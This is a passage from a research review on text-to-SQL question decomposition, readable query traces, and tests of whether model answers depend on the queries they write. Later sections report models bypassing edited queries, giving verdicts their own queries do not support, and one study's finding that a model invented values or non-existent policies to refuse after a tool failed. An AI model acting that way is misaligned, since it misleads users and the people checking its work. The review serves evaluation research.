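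In other cases, a step needs a value from an earlier one. To find games with above-average attendance, for example, the query first has to calculate the average. In *Memo-SQL*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this hierarchical decomposition and have the model work from the innermost part of the question outwards. They also use two other ways of splitting, one sub-question per table and one basic operation at a time. Their system can keep a question whole if the model judges that it is too simple to split or that splitting would only complicate it.

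Sui and colleagues use parallel sub-questions only for parts of a question that don't depend on each other. They handle dependent parts by building the query clause by clause. They instruct the model to split the question at words such as "who" and "when", and to make each sub-question understandable without the others. Parallel sub-questions contributed little to the system's accuracy. Removing them lowered its score on WikiTableQuestions by 1.8 points, while removing clause-by-clause construction lowered it by 17.0 and removing the division of work between SQL and the model lowered it by 18.8. On a set of 57 hard questions, parallel sub-questions helped most with comparisons, but even there they only raised the number of correct answers from seven to nine out of 16.

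A system can also combine both kinds of decomposition. In *DecoSearch* (2026), Schafir, Zheng and colleagues have the model draw up a graph that shows which sub-questions depend on which. Independent ones can run in parallel, while dependent ones contain a placeholder for an earlier result. For the question of how many games Minnesota's first visitor played, which DATER can't split, the graph would have two steps:

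```
[0] Which team was the first to visit Minnesota?    Detroit
[1] How many games did @[0] play?                   1
```

The system replaces `@[0]` with "Detroit" before the model writes the second query. The placeholder works like a blank in DATER, except that the result goes into the next question instead of a finished sentence. If a step returns up to 100 rows, the system inserts them as a list. It stores longer results in a temporary table that the next query can use.

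If the first query had returned Dallas by mistake, the second would have counted Dallas's games correctly, and the answer would still be wrong. DecoSearch can revise its graph only when a query fails to run, so it would not catch a query that runs but returns the wrong team.

### Sub-questions as a draft

Some systems split a question only to help the model write one long query. DIN-SQL (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023), an early example, divides the writing into smaller tasks and then has the model correct its draft.

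*CHASE-SQL* (Pourreza, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a model write several candidate queries using three methods. In the first, the model splits the question, drafts a partial query for each sub-question and assembles them. In the second, it reasons through the steps a database would take, such as finding the tables and matching their rows. In the third, it writes example questions and queries for the database and uses them as a guide. A separately trained model then compares the candidates in pairs and selects one.

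CHASE-SQL scored 73.0%, the highest score at the time, on the test set of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark that requires understanding what the databases contain. The gain came from choosing among different candidate queries as well as from splitting questions. In a preliminary test on BIRD's development set, a single query from the model Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 63.0% of the time. Choosing the most common result among several queries raised this to 68.8%, and always picking a correct query when there was one would have raised it to 82.8%.

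Yang and colleagues split questions for the same reason. They observe that a model that chooses its own sub-questions tends to produce nearly the same ones every time, so a vote among the resulting queries helps little. They combine three ways of splitting a question with three styles of SQL to get nine candidate queries.

CHASE-SQL's sub-questions are less useful to someone checking the model's work than the steps in Plan-of-SQLs. The model drafts partial queries and writes the final query in a single call, so there are no intermediate results to inspect. It also removes redundant clauses at the end, so parts of the drafts may not appear in the query that runs.

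### Does splitting still raise accuracy?

A poor split could lower accuracy with earlier models too. Eyal and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on questions from Spider, another text-to-SQL benchmark. It was right 77.4% of the time when it wrote QPL and 73.3% when it wrote SQL, so a language made of simple steps helped. But accuracy fell to 69.1% when one model first split the question in ordinary language and a second wrote QPL from the result. Poor sub-questions caused the drop, since correct ones raised accuracy to about 83%.

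Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?*, ran a controlled comparison on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. Each model wrote SQL in four ways: directly, after a chain of thought, after splitting the question, and directly with a revision only if the query caused an error or returned no rows. The table gives the percentage of queries that passed execution match. The last three models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

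| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Split question | Direct, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.7 | 54.0 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.8 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.8 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| o3-mini | 54.1 | 53.5 | 53.1 | 55.9 |

Splitting the question raised the first three models' scores by 0.9 to 1.8 points and slightly lowered the scores of all three reasoning models. This is probably because a reasoning model already breaks the problem down by itself, so telling it to do so only adds work. Lin and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, because the models also differ in ability and in who made them. GPT-5.4 produced only 66 tokens per question when it wrote SQL directly, so it evidently wasn't reasoning at length, and the result might be different if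 it did.

Repair helped every model. Lin and colleagues point out that running a query gives the model information it didn't have when it wrote the query. Splitting the question in their test gave the model no such information, because it wrote the sub-questions and the final query in one call and no intermediate query ran.

DecoSearch does run its intermediate queries, and the results are no more encouraging. On 770 BIRD questions, Schafir and colleagues compared three versions of the system, using the model DeepSeek-V3:

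| Version | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Split every question | 58.8 |
| Write one query first | 68.1 |
| Split only the questions that a model judges complex | 69.5 |

Splitting every question lowered accuracy by more than nine points compared with starting from one query. Each extra step adds a chance of error. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets three in a row right only about 73% of the time. Splitting only the complex questions raised accuracy by 1.4 points, or 11 questions out of 770, a difference that could be due to chance.

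Chain-of-Query's lead of 14 points with GPT-4.1, which seems to conflict with these results, is on a different task. Tables in WikiTableQuestions often have numbers and notes in the same cell, and a model that reads the query's result can handle these better than SQL can. BIRD uses execution match, so the query itself must return the answer. Most of Chain-of-Query's advantage also comes from building queries gradually and letting the model do the last step, not from its sub-questions.

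Splitting a question in advance therefore no longer seems a good general way to raise accuracy on databases. It may still help with a minority of complex questions, and with models that don't reason at length. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Schafir and colleagues tested a reasoning model that runs each intermediate query and gets the result before writing the next. Both teams also used BIRD and the original Spider rather than Spider 2.0, a newer benchmark with databases on the scale of a large company's, where splitting may help more because the queries are long. Until such tests exist, the better reason to split a question is to give a checker smaller steps to examine, though a system that splits every question may produce more wrong answers.

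## Whether readable steps help people and models check an answer

To check a long piece of written reasoning, a reader first has to find the sentences the answer depends on. Reasoning models try approaches, drop them and correct themselves in one continuous text. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model QwQ-32B wrote an average of 456 steps per competition mathematics problem.

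Lee and colleagues collected 1,260 pieces of reasoning from five models, three of them reasoning models. One language model split each text into steps, another linked each step to the earlier ones it drew on, and a third judged whether the steps in mathematics and science problems were correct. In the reasoning models' texts, 79.6% of the incorrect steps did not connect to the final answer, 14.4% contributed to a wrong answer, and 6.0% contributed to a right one. A mistake that a reader spots in these texts therefore most likely did not affect the answer, often because it was in an approach the model later abandoned.

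The true share may be lower, because every link the linking model missed could make a mistake look unconnected. The linking model scored 0.646 out of 1 on hand-annotated texts. The links also record what a reader would infer from the text, which may differ from what influenced the model that wrote it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that products such as ChatGPT often leave out the steps, so many users never read them.

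In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested with 50 people whether dividing the text into labelled parts makes answers easier to check. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic in six formats, and the researchers planted one mistake in some of the solutions. The table gives the results for three of the formats.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Planted mistake located | False alarms on correct solutions |
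|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Sub-questions solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |

The plan was the most popular of the six formats, yet readers located only slightly more than half the mistakes in it. The difference in false alarms, 20.8% against 7.7%, is less certain. Each format received at most 50 judgements, about half of them on correct solutions, so the difference amounts to roughly three people. But there is no sign here that splitting up the text makes mistakes easier to find. All the solutions were written text, with no queries that a reader could run.

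### Reruns and highlighted cells

A chain of queries makes it easier to see which steps matter, because each query names the table it works on, and a reader can rerun any step that looks doubtful.

A system can also show each step as a coloured table. Plan-of-SQLs, from Nguyen and colleagues, works through a table in small SQL steps and adds a column of row numbers before each query runs. The numbers that remain afterwards identify the rows the query kept, and the text of the query identifies the columns it used. The system colours those rows and columns yellow and the cells that met the condition green, and adds a sentence describing the step. Because the colours come from running the query, they show what it did even if the sentence describes it badly.

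Colours are less informative when a model has picked the rows. One TabFact statement is that the Kentucky Wildcats, an American football team, kept their opponents scoreless in four games. DATER picked those four games and a fifth in which the opponents scored seven points. The highlighting shows the extra row but not why DATER picked it.

### Predicting an answer and catching a wrong one

Nguyen and colleagues used two tasks to test explanations from four systems on TabFact statements. In forward simulation, a reader gets the table, the statement and the explanation without the answer, and has to predict what the system answered. Five language models and 32 computer science students did this task, and the students gave 800 responses, about 200 per system. In verification, which only the language models did, the reader also gets the system's answer and decides whether it is right.

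| Explanation from | Students predicting (%) | Models predicting (%) | Models verifying (%) | Llama-3.1-405B verifying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SQL query | 83.7 | 65.7–84.3 | 49.9–75.3 | 75.3 |
| DATER | 86.5 | 73.6–91.4 | 55.4–77.6 | 77.6 |
| Chain-of-Table | 84.3 | 76.5–84.2 | 60.4–79.3 | 77.1 |
| Plan-of-SQLs | 93.0 | 81.6–90.6 | 72.1–80.0 | 78.5 |

The students predicted Plan-of-SQLs' outputs most accurately, but its lead over DATER was only about 13 responses in 200. They chose which system's explanations to work with, so the groups may have differed in ability. Those who chose the single query saw no intermediate tables and had to work out the query's result in their heads.

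A student could score well without using the explanation, by working out the right verdict from the table and the statement and guessing that the system had reached it too. This strategy succeeds as often as the system is right, which on TabFact was 78–83% of the time for Plan-of-SQLs and 65% for a single query. The students beat it by 10 to 15 points with Plan-of-SQLs, by about 19 with the single query, and by at most four with Chain-of-Table. By this measure, the single query was the most useful explanation. The comparison is rough, because students make mistakes of their own and the sampled statements may have been easier or harder than average, but it suggests that people who know SQL can learn a lot from a single query.

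A reader could predict every answer correctly by following the steps and still miss a wrong one, because catching an error requires noticing that a step should have been different. One TabFact statement gives the score of the golfer Thomas Bjørn at the 1998 Open Championship, and the table spells his surname slightly differently. The first query from Plan-of-SQLs searched for the statement's spelling and found no rows. A reader who sees the empty table can predict that the system will answer "false". But TabFact counts the statement as true, and to see why, the reader has to realise that the two spellings refer to one golfer. Nguyen and colleagues argue that "false" was the right answer because the spellings refer to different people.

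### Verification by model judges

Verification is closer to what a user needs, and here too Plan-of-SQLs came first on TabFact with all five judges. Its explanations led those from a single query by 22 points with GPT-4 but by only three with Llama-3.1-405B. The lead may vary because a more capable judge works out the verdict from the table and relies less on the explanation.

The scores are also low. A judge that approved every Plan-of-SQLs answer without reading anything would score 78–83%, the system's own accuracy, while the real judges scored between 72.1% and 80.0%. The judges did better against this baseline on WikiTableQuestions, where the system is right only 55–59% of the time and three OpenAI judges reached 71.9–74.5%. There, though, GPT-4 did slightly better with DATER's explanations (73.5%) than with those from Plan-of-SQLs (72.4%). No judge was shown the answer and the table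 without an explanation, so the results allow a comparison of the explanations but don't show that any of them helped.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for people in such tests, because one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, made the same prediction as the students for 90.6% of the Plan-of-SQLs explanations. But two readers who are right 93% and 91% of the time would agree about 85% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The agreement was also measured on the prediction task, which leaves open whether people would catch the same wrong answers as the models.

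With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the verification test also included what Nguyen and colleagues call self-explanation, in which a model answers the question directly and then explains its answer. Such an explanation need not match how the model reached the answer. The judge ranked self-explanations last of the five kinds every time, yet it verified 68.0% of answers correctly with them, compared with 55.4% for both a single query and DATER, and 61.4% for Chain-of-Table. Only Plan-of-SQLs did better, at 76.7%.

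This result makes sense if checking an answer is separate from finding out how the model got it. In the printed example, the self-explanation lists the opponents' score in each of the Wildcats' ten games. A checker can compare that list with the table line by line, and if the list is right, the verdict is too, however the model reached it. At least for short tables, an unfaithful explanation can therefore still be good evidence about whether the answer is correct.

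### Which parts of the explanation matter

Nguyen and colleagues removed one part of Plan-of-SQLs at a time to find out what made its explanations useful. In one version, a step could contain several conditions. In another, the model wrote SQL commands without first planning in ordinary language. In a third, the model rewrote the table at each step instead of running SQL. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of each version, and a separate test measured how often the system's own answers were right. The table gives the change in percentage points from the full system.

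| Removed | Judge's accuracy, TabFact | Judge's accuracy, WikiTableQuestions | System's accuracy, TabFact | System's accuracy, WikiTableQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-condition steps | −0.09 | −0.19 | −4.59 | −9.30 |
| Plan in ordinary language | −8.78 | −5.73 | −4.80 | −11.05 |
| SQL execution | −12.55 | −5.39 | −2.86 | −32.37 |

Limiting each step to one condition made almost no difference to the judge. The 0.09-point difference on TabFact is about two statements out of 2,024. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that modern models tend to reason in small steps anyway, so lifting the limit changes little. That is hard to reconcile with the last two columns, where lifting it lowered the system's accuracy by 4.6 and 9.3 points. The steps must have changed for many questions, and the judge did about as well with the new ones.

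The evidence for small steps is that they help the model write correct queries, which is different from helping someone check them. A person might still gain more from small steps than GPT-4o-mini did, since a tired analyst may not be able to take in three conditions in one sentence as a language model can. Nguyen and colleagues believe that people do benefit, and they print examples of crowded steps with confusing highlights, but they tested this part of the design only on the model.

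Removing SQL execution hurt the judge most on TabFact. Without execution, the system was wrong on about 20.2% of statements, while the judge was wrong on 35.8%. Even if the judge approved every wrong answer, it must also have rejected correct answers on at least 15.6% of statements. The same calculation gives a minimum of 6% for the full system. (This assumes that both tests used the same set of answers.) Executed SQL may therefore have helped largely by making the judge more likely to accept correct answers. A single accuracy score can't show whether it also helped the judge catch more wrong answers, which would matter to a user who doubts an answer.

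### What "100% faithfulness" covers

The "100% faithfulness" that Nguyen and colleagues claim for Plan-of-SQLs does not hold when the system falls back on asking the model directly. When every query runs, the claim holds for how the queries produce the answer, but it doesn't cover why the model chose them.

Suppose a user who clearly hopes for a yes asks whether Minnesota played at home more often than away. The answer is no if the query matches the name exactly and yes if it uses the pattern `LIKE 'Minnesota%'`. A model might use the pattern because the table contains a second spelling, or because it gives the answer the user wants. The SQL and the trace would be the same in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no AI system is entirely interpretable and that how the model writes the steps stays hidden.

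An explanation can also be faithful and wrong. With GPT-4o-mini, 95.4% of the system's errors on TabFact came from the plan, and the rest came from cases where the SQL failed and the model's direct answer was also wrong. In two of the printed errors, the statement was about a particular player but the plan had no step to check the player's name, so every query ran as written and together they produced the wrong answer.

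### People who find and repair mistakes

Unlike the students in the forward simulation test, the 26 participants in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) had to find mistakes. They had 45 minutes to repair as many incorrect queries from text-to-SQL models as they could. For some queries they had only the SQL and its result, and for others they could use one of three tools. The first, DIY, splits the query into shorter ones, explains each in ordinary language and shows its result. The second draws the query as a diagram. The third, MISP, asks the user questions in a chat and rewrites the query.

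| Help available | Repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair | Ranked most useful by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct editing) | 55% | 110 seconds | 7 people |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 111 seconds | 13 people |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds | 5 people |
| Chat | 53% | 129 seconds | 1 person |

Half the participants liked the step-by-step explanation best, but it made no measurable difference to how many queries they repaired. The differences among the four conditions were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.82).

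The questionnaire and interviews suggest a reason. Most participants thought the step-by-step explanation was good for finding errors. One realised something was wrong when an intermediate query returned nothing. But half said the explanation was no use for repairing errors. Users could swap one column or value for another through the tool's menus, but they had to add a missing clause by hand, and the tool gave them little help with checking the new query.

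Experience also affected how often people used the step-by-step tool. Novices used it on 86% of the queries that came with it, and experts on 53%. One expert called running the pieces separately "very redundant and time-consuming", since most errors were visible at first glance.

Ning and colleagues measured only repairs, so the evidence that the tools help people find errors comes from what participants said. All the queries were wrong, so participants could not raise false alarms, which were the main weakness of sub-questions in the study by Lim and colleagues. When participants ignored a tool, the researchers counted the task as direct editing. Experts ignored tools most often, so this rule probably raised the score for direct editing and may hide a small benefit from the tools.

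If repair is the obstacle, one solution is to let people edit the explanation. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called STEPS that does this. A model first writes a complete SQL query. A program with fixed rules then splits the query into clauses, puts them in the order a database runs them, and turns each into a sentence. For the hockey table, one sentence might be "Keep the records where home is Minnesota". The user could change this to "where home starts with Minnesota", and STEPS would rewrite only that clause. It applies simple edits, such as a new column name, directly to the SQL and uses a trained model for the rest.

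Because fixed rules produce the sentences from the finished query, they are less likely to differ from the SQL than the sentences in Plan-of-SQLs.

Tian and colleagues compared STEPS with MISP and their own version of DIY. Twenty-four people each had ten minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks. Ten of them had never used SQL, and four were fluent in it.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Share of completed tasks that were correct |
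|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |

These are large differences, and people who had never used SQL did about as well with STEPS as the experts did. In written comments, 22 of the 24 participants praised the step-by-step explanations. But the study had no version of STEPS with read-only explanations, so it can't separate the effect of understanding the query from that of being able to fix it easily. Participants also couldn't edit the SQL directly, and in the study by Ning and colleagues, direct editing worked as well as any of the tools tested. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the gain came from editing.

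Tian and colleagues also report an accuracy of 97.9% on Spider, up from 57.6% for the underlying model alone. That figure comes from a simulated user that has the right query and corrects every wrong step. Real people got an average of 5.7 out of eight tasks right, or 71%. Time pressure accounts for some of the difference, but about one in seven of the tasks that people finished was still wrong. In those cases, they had the explanation in front of them and accepted a query that didn't do what the task required.

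The same group later built SQLucid, which also links the explanation to the data. *SQLucid* (2024) notes that non-experts want concise explanations and easily get lost in long queries. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, report that in a test with 30 people, SQLucid users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 67% for DIY and 56% for MISP. The result for STEPS was almost the same.

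Ipeirotis and Zheng ran a study with 20 people who already knew SQL. Ten wrote their queries by hand. The other ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote the query and the user could read it, edit it or ask for another before running it. Tool users spent about 31% less time per query but got 46% of answers right, against 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. With so few people, the gap could be chance (p = 0.08), and it narrows to 50% against 64% without one participant whose session kept timing out. The study gives no evidence that being able to read the query made up for not having written it.

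One task asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query containing `'%Adam%'`, which matches those letters anywhere in a name. It returned 39 authors, including Douglas Adams, but the correct number was 21. All four people knew SQL, and the pattern was visible in a short query.

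## Whether the answer depends on the query the model wrote

If a system returns the database's result as its answer, the answer depends on the query by design. But in DATER and Chain-of-Query, a model writes the answer after the queries have run. DATER's model could ignore the query results and count the rows itself, and the trace would look the same. One test of whether the answer depends on the query is to change the query, keep the question and table the same, and check whether the answer changes as the new query implies.

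### Planted mistakes in written steps

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, planting mistakes in written reasoning instead of queries. When the model answered sub-questions in separate contexts, the planted mistakes changed 33.6% of its answers, up from 9.6%, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%.

In the separate-context version, the model first lists its sub-questions, some of which refer to the answers to others. It answers the ones that don't depend on other answers, inserts those answers into the remaining sub-questions, and repeats this until it has what it needs. A later sub-question may contain an earlier answer word for word, which helps explain why a mistake is more likely to carry through to the end. But the last call gives the model the original question and all the sub-answers, so it can still ignore any that don't fit the answer it was already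 likely to give.

Even in this version, the planted mistakes left about two-thirds of the answers unchanged. It's hard to say how many should have changed, because the questions were multiple choice and a mistake in one step can leave the same option looking best. Queries avoid this problem because running an edited query gives the exact answer that should follow from it.

### Changing the query

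*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this property. In the part that uses tables, a model receives a TabFact statement and its table, writes a query that would check the statement, and then writes a verdict of true or false. No database runs the query at this point, so the model has to work out the result itself. The experimenters then edit the query and give the model the same statement and table again, with the edited query already at the start of its reply, so the model adds only the verdict.

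Let C(m) be the verdict that query m gives when a program runs it on the table. For statement i, the model's own query and verdict are mᵢ and yᵢ. The edited query is mᵢ*, and the verdict that the model then gives is yᵢ*. With slightly simplified symbols, the two main scores over N statements are:

```
Self-consistency     =  (1/N) Σ 1[ C(mᵢ) = yᵢ ]
Strong faithfulness  =  (1/N) Σ 1[ C(mᵢ) = yᵢ  and  C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ* ]
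```

1[ ] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Self-consistency is therefore the share of statements for which the model's verdict matches the result of its own query. (The voting method in DATER has the same name but is unrelated.) A model can score well on this without using the query, because a correct query and a correct reading of the table lead to the same verdict. Strong faithfulness also requires the second verdict to match the result of the edited query, so it can't exceed self-consistency.

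Suppose the table is `games` and the statement is "Three games drew more than 16,000 people". In the small query language that the models had to use for TabFact, a correct query and an edited version would be:

```
Model's query:   eq{count{filter_greater{all_rows; attendance; 16000}}; 3}=True
Edited query:    eq{count{filter_less{all_rows; attendance; 16000}}; 3}=True
```

The model's query keeps the rows with attendance above 16,000, counts them and compares the count with 3. The count is 3, so the verdict is "true". The edit changes `filter_greater` to `filter_less`. Only the 2 February game had a recorded attendance below 16,000, so the count becomes 1 and the verdict that follows from the query is "false".

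A model that works from the query should now answer "false", while one that works from the table will find the same three well-attended games and answer "true" again. If the model's first verdict was "true", the statement counts towards self-consistency whatever the second verdict is, but towards strong faithfulness only if the second verdict is "false".

This is a counterfactual edit, which corrupts a correct query. When the model's own query is wrong, the experimenters correct it instead. For example, if the model had written 17000 instead of 16000, its query would have counted two games and returned "false". The experimenters would replace it with the correct query and check whether the verdict changed to "true".

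### Results for twelve models

Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. They switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode to make the comparison fair. Besides TabFact, they used three tasks in which a different written structure determines the answer. In RiceChem, the model grades a chemistry student's work by filling in a true-or-false checklist. In AVeriTeC, it fills in a checklist about the evidence for a claim. In CRUXEval, it writes down the value of each variable as a short program runs, then gives the program's output.

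| Dataset | Items | Self-consistency, average | Strong faithfulness, average | Self-consistency, Qwen3-235B | Strong faithfulness, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | 1,252 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| RiceChem | 1,233 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| AVeriTeC | 178 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| CRUXEval | 788 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

On TabFact, the verdict of Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched its own query for 66% of statements. In about 85% of those cases (56% of all statements), it also matched the edited query. A model that answered correctly from the table alone would fail every counterfactual edit. The query must therefore have strongly influenced this model's verdicts, even though no database ran it.

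The average strong score is much lower, at 0.22, but most of the shortfall existed before anyone edited a query. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model that guessed would match the result of its own query about half the time, provided the query ran. The average self-consistency of 0.29 suggests that many queries didn't run or that many replies weren't in the form the scoring program expected. Llama-3.2 3B scored 0.00, almost certainly because of a formatting failure.

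The query language probably made this worse. It has about twenty operations, which the prompt lists, and the models will have seen far more SQL in training. Every query must also end in `=True` or `=False`, so a model could copy its verdict from that ending. If it did, its verdict would stay the same after any edit that left the ending alone, and the model would seem to have failed to follow the query. The models might do better with SQL, but nobody has shown that with this test.

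The drop between the two scores is more informative than the scores themselves. Roughly a quarter of the TabFact cases that passed the first check failed the second, compared with about half on CRUXEval.

### Corrupting a query and repairing one

Models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, and TabFact showed one of the clearest differences. This is surprising because a corrected query agrees with the table, so a model could reach the expected verdict from either one, whereas a counterfactual query contradicts the table.

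Somov and colleagues conclude that edits are better at disrupting an existing answer than at repairing a wrong one. But the two kinds of edit apply to different statements. A statement gets a correction only if the model wrote a wrong query for it, which is more likely when the statement is complicated. The right query for such a statement is probably long, and its result is hard to work out without a database. The difficulty of the statements may therefore explain some of the difference between the two kinds of edit.

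If a person repairs a query in a trace, running the repaired query is safer than giving it back to the model and trusting the new answer.

### Stronger instructions and training

The standard prompt doesn't mention that someone might edit the query, so a model could reasonably treat an edit as a mistake and rely on the table. Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts. In one, they warned the model of possible edits and told it to give the query priority over the original context. In the other, they called the query "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

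On TabFact, the strong score of Qwen3-235B barely moved (from 0.56 to 0.57 with the milder warning), and neither prompt helped Qwen-3 8B. Both prompts lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score from 0.17 to 0.09. The effects on AVeriTeC were larger but mixed. The stronger prompt raised Qwen-3 32B's score from 0.50 to 0.76 and lowered Qwen3-235B's from 0.10 to 0.01.

Training worked better than prompting overall, although the gains on TabFact were small. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour one over the other. The preferred reply followed the edited structure, and the other kept the original answer. On RiceChem, this raised the strong score of Qwen-3 8B from 0.52 to 0.73. The results on TabFact were odd:

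| Model | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Strong faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.76 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.18 |

After training, both models were much more accurate, but their verdicts depended on their queries only a little more than before. Qwen-3 8B gave the right verdict for 79% of statements, but its verdict matched its own query for only 33%. So for at least 46% of statements, the verdict was right but did not match the query. A reader who took those queries as the reasons for the verdicts would have been misled.

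### Having a program run the query

In another experiment, Somov and colleagues had an outside program do the last step. The model wrote its query and then copied it into a tool call, a request for the program to run it. The program's result counted as the model's verdict. For eight models, they compared the gap between the two scores with and without the tool. With the tool, the gap fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and dataset.

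This result is nearly inevitable because the program always returns what the query implies, so a model can fail only by passing on something other than the query in its reply. After an edit, the test measures whether the model copies the edited query into the tool call or goes back to its own version. Most models copied reliably, but some small ones struggled. On RiceChem, where the model had to turn its checklist into a list of true and false values, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26.

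The small gap doesn't show that the models would have used the query if they had written the verdict themselves. This may not matter to someone building a system, because the model can't replace the answer if the answer is the program's result. Plan-of-SQLs ties its answers to its queries in the same way.

But average TabFact accuracy across the twelve models fell from 49% when the models wrote the verdict to 28% when the program ran the query. Many queries were evidently wrong or unusable, and the models had often reached the right verdict anyway by reading the table. Qwen3-235B wrote better queries, and its accuracy fell less, from 73% to 66%. If a system can't write good queries, basing its answers on them helps little, except that a checker can see where the wrong answers came from.

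### Failed calculation or bypass

When a model's answer doesn't match the result of an edited query, the model may have executed the query incorrectly, since filtering and counting rows without a database is error-prone. Or it may have ignored the query and answered from the statement and the table.

Somov and colleagues conclude that the problem is "largely computational" because the tool almost removes it. But the tool would remove it under either explanation, since it both does the calculation for the model and keeps the model from answering from the table.

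The code-tracing results suggest that models bypass the trace. In one printed example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. The edit changes the trace to y = 7, which should lead to an output of 14. Since doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4, a model that still answered 8 would have gone back to the code and the input.

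Qwen3-235B had the highest self-consistency of any model on this task, at 0.74, but its strong score was 0.16. The gap was much smaller for the smallest Qwen model, which scored 0.26 and 0.13. This makes sense if a model that is good at working out programs needs the trace less. Somov and colleagues call the failure on this task active bypass.

Bypass isn't always a fault. If a step is edited to read 3 + 1 = 7, the model may treat the edit as a slip and correct it. It can't point out the conflict because the test allows it to write only the final value. But even when the correction is reasonable, somebody who edits a step to change the answer will find that the edit doesn't change it.

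On TabFact, the explanations are harder to tell apart, because a model has to go through the rows whether it follows the query or the statement. Strong scores rose with size in the Qwen family, from 0.08 for the smallest model to 0.56 for the largest. This fits the idea that the main obstacles with tables are writing a valid query and doing the calculation.

Calculation is less of an obstacle for models that reason at length. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) had four such models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, predict the output of 427 short programs on several kinds of input. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, and giving the models a tool corrected 58% of the errors that came from miscalculation. If such a model failed to follow an edited query, bypass would be a more likely explanation than miscalculation. The intervention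 test has not yet shown whether such models follow edited queries, because none of the twelve models tested reasoned at length before answering.

### Answers after a query returns nothing usable

In many systems, a model writes the final reply after the query runs on a real database, so the answer may not depend on the query's result. This risk is greatest when the result contains nothing the model can use.

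*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for values from fictional internal systems, such as an account's balance. The model had to call a tool to get each value, and the tool always returned something unusable. In 14.10% of replies to the 688 questions in the main analysis, the model either presented a value that the result did not support or refused for an invented reason, such as a policy that didn't exist. Sethi and colleagues classify both as dishonest.

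| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error code or a timeout | 0.0% |
| A reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A reply without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A garbled value | 23.3% |
| The word "redacted" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The model's replies were honest every time the tool reported an error. All the dishonest replies came when the tool reported success and the model had to detect that the value was missing or useless.

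Models are often in that position when they query databases. If somebody asks for the attendance on 9 February, a query on `games` runs without an error and returns `NULL`. The honest reply is that the table doesn't record the attendance. A model that answered "zero", or offered 17,000 because the other games drew about that many, would be making up a value even though its query was correct. The closest case in the test is the one with no data, where one message was that the query had run and returned no rows. The 8.1% rate in that case is seven replies out of 86.

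An instruction to start the reply with a status line, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", reduced dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%, or about six out of 688. An instruction to check the result, without a status line, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the status line works because it gives the model a recognised alternative to answering. Software can also read the line and stop a failed lookup from reaching the user as an answer.

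These percentages come mainly from one model. Another Gemini model judged the replies, and only 30 of them were checked by hand. Three further models showed a similar pattern in fewer tests. The status line also doesn't flag a wrong value that looks usable. For example, a query that counts two home games for Minnesota instead of three would get an "OK".

### Results that the model overrides or stretches

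Models also ignore results that are correct. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied models that run code while solving mathematics problems. One problem was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code returned 17, which is right, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and gave that as its answer.

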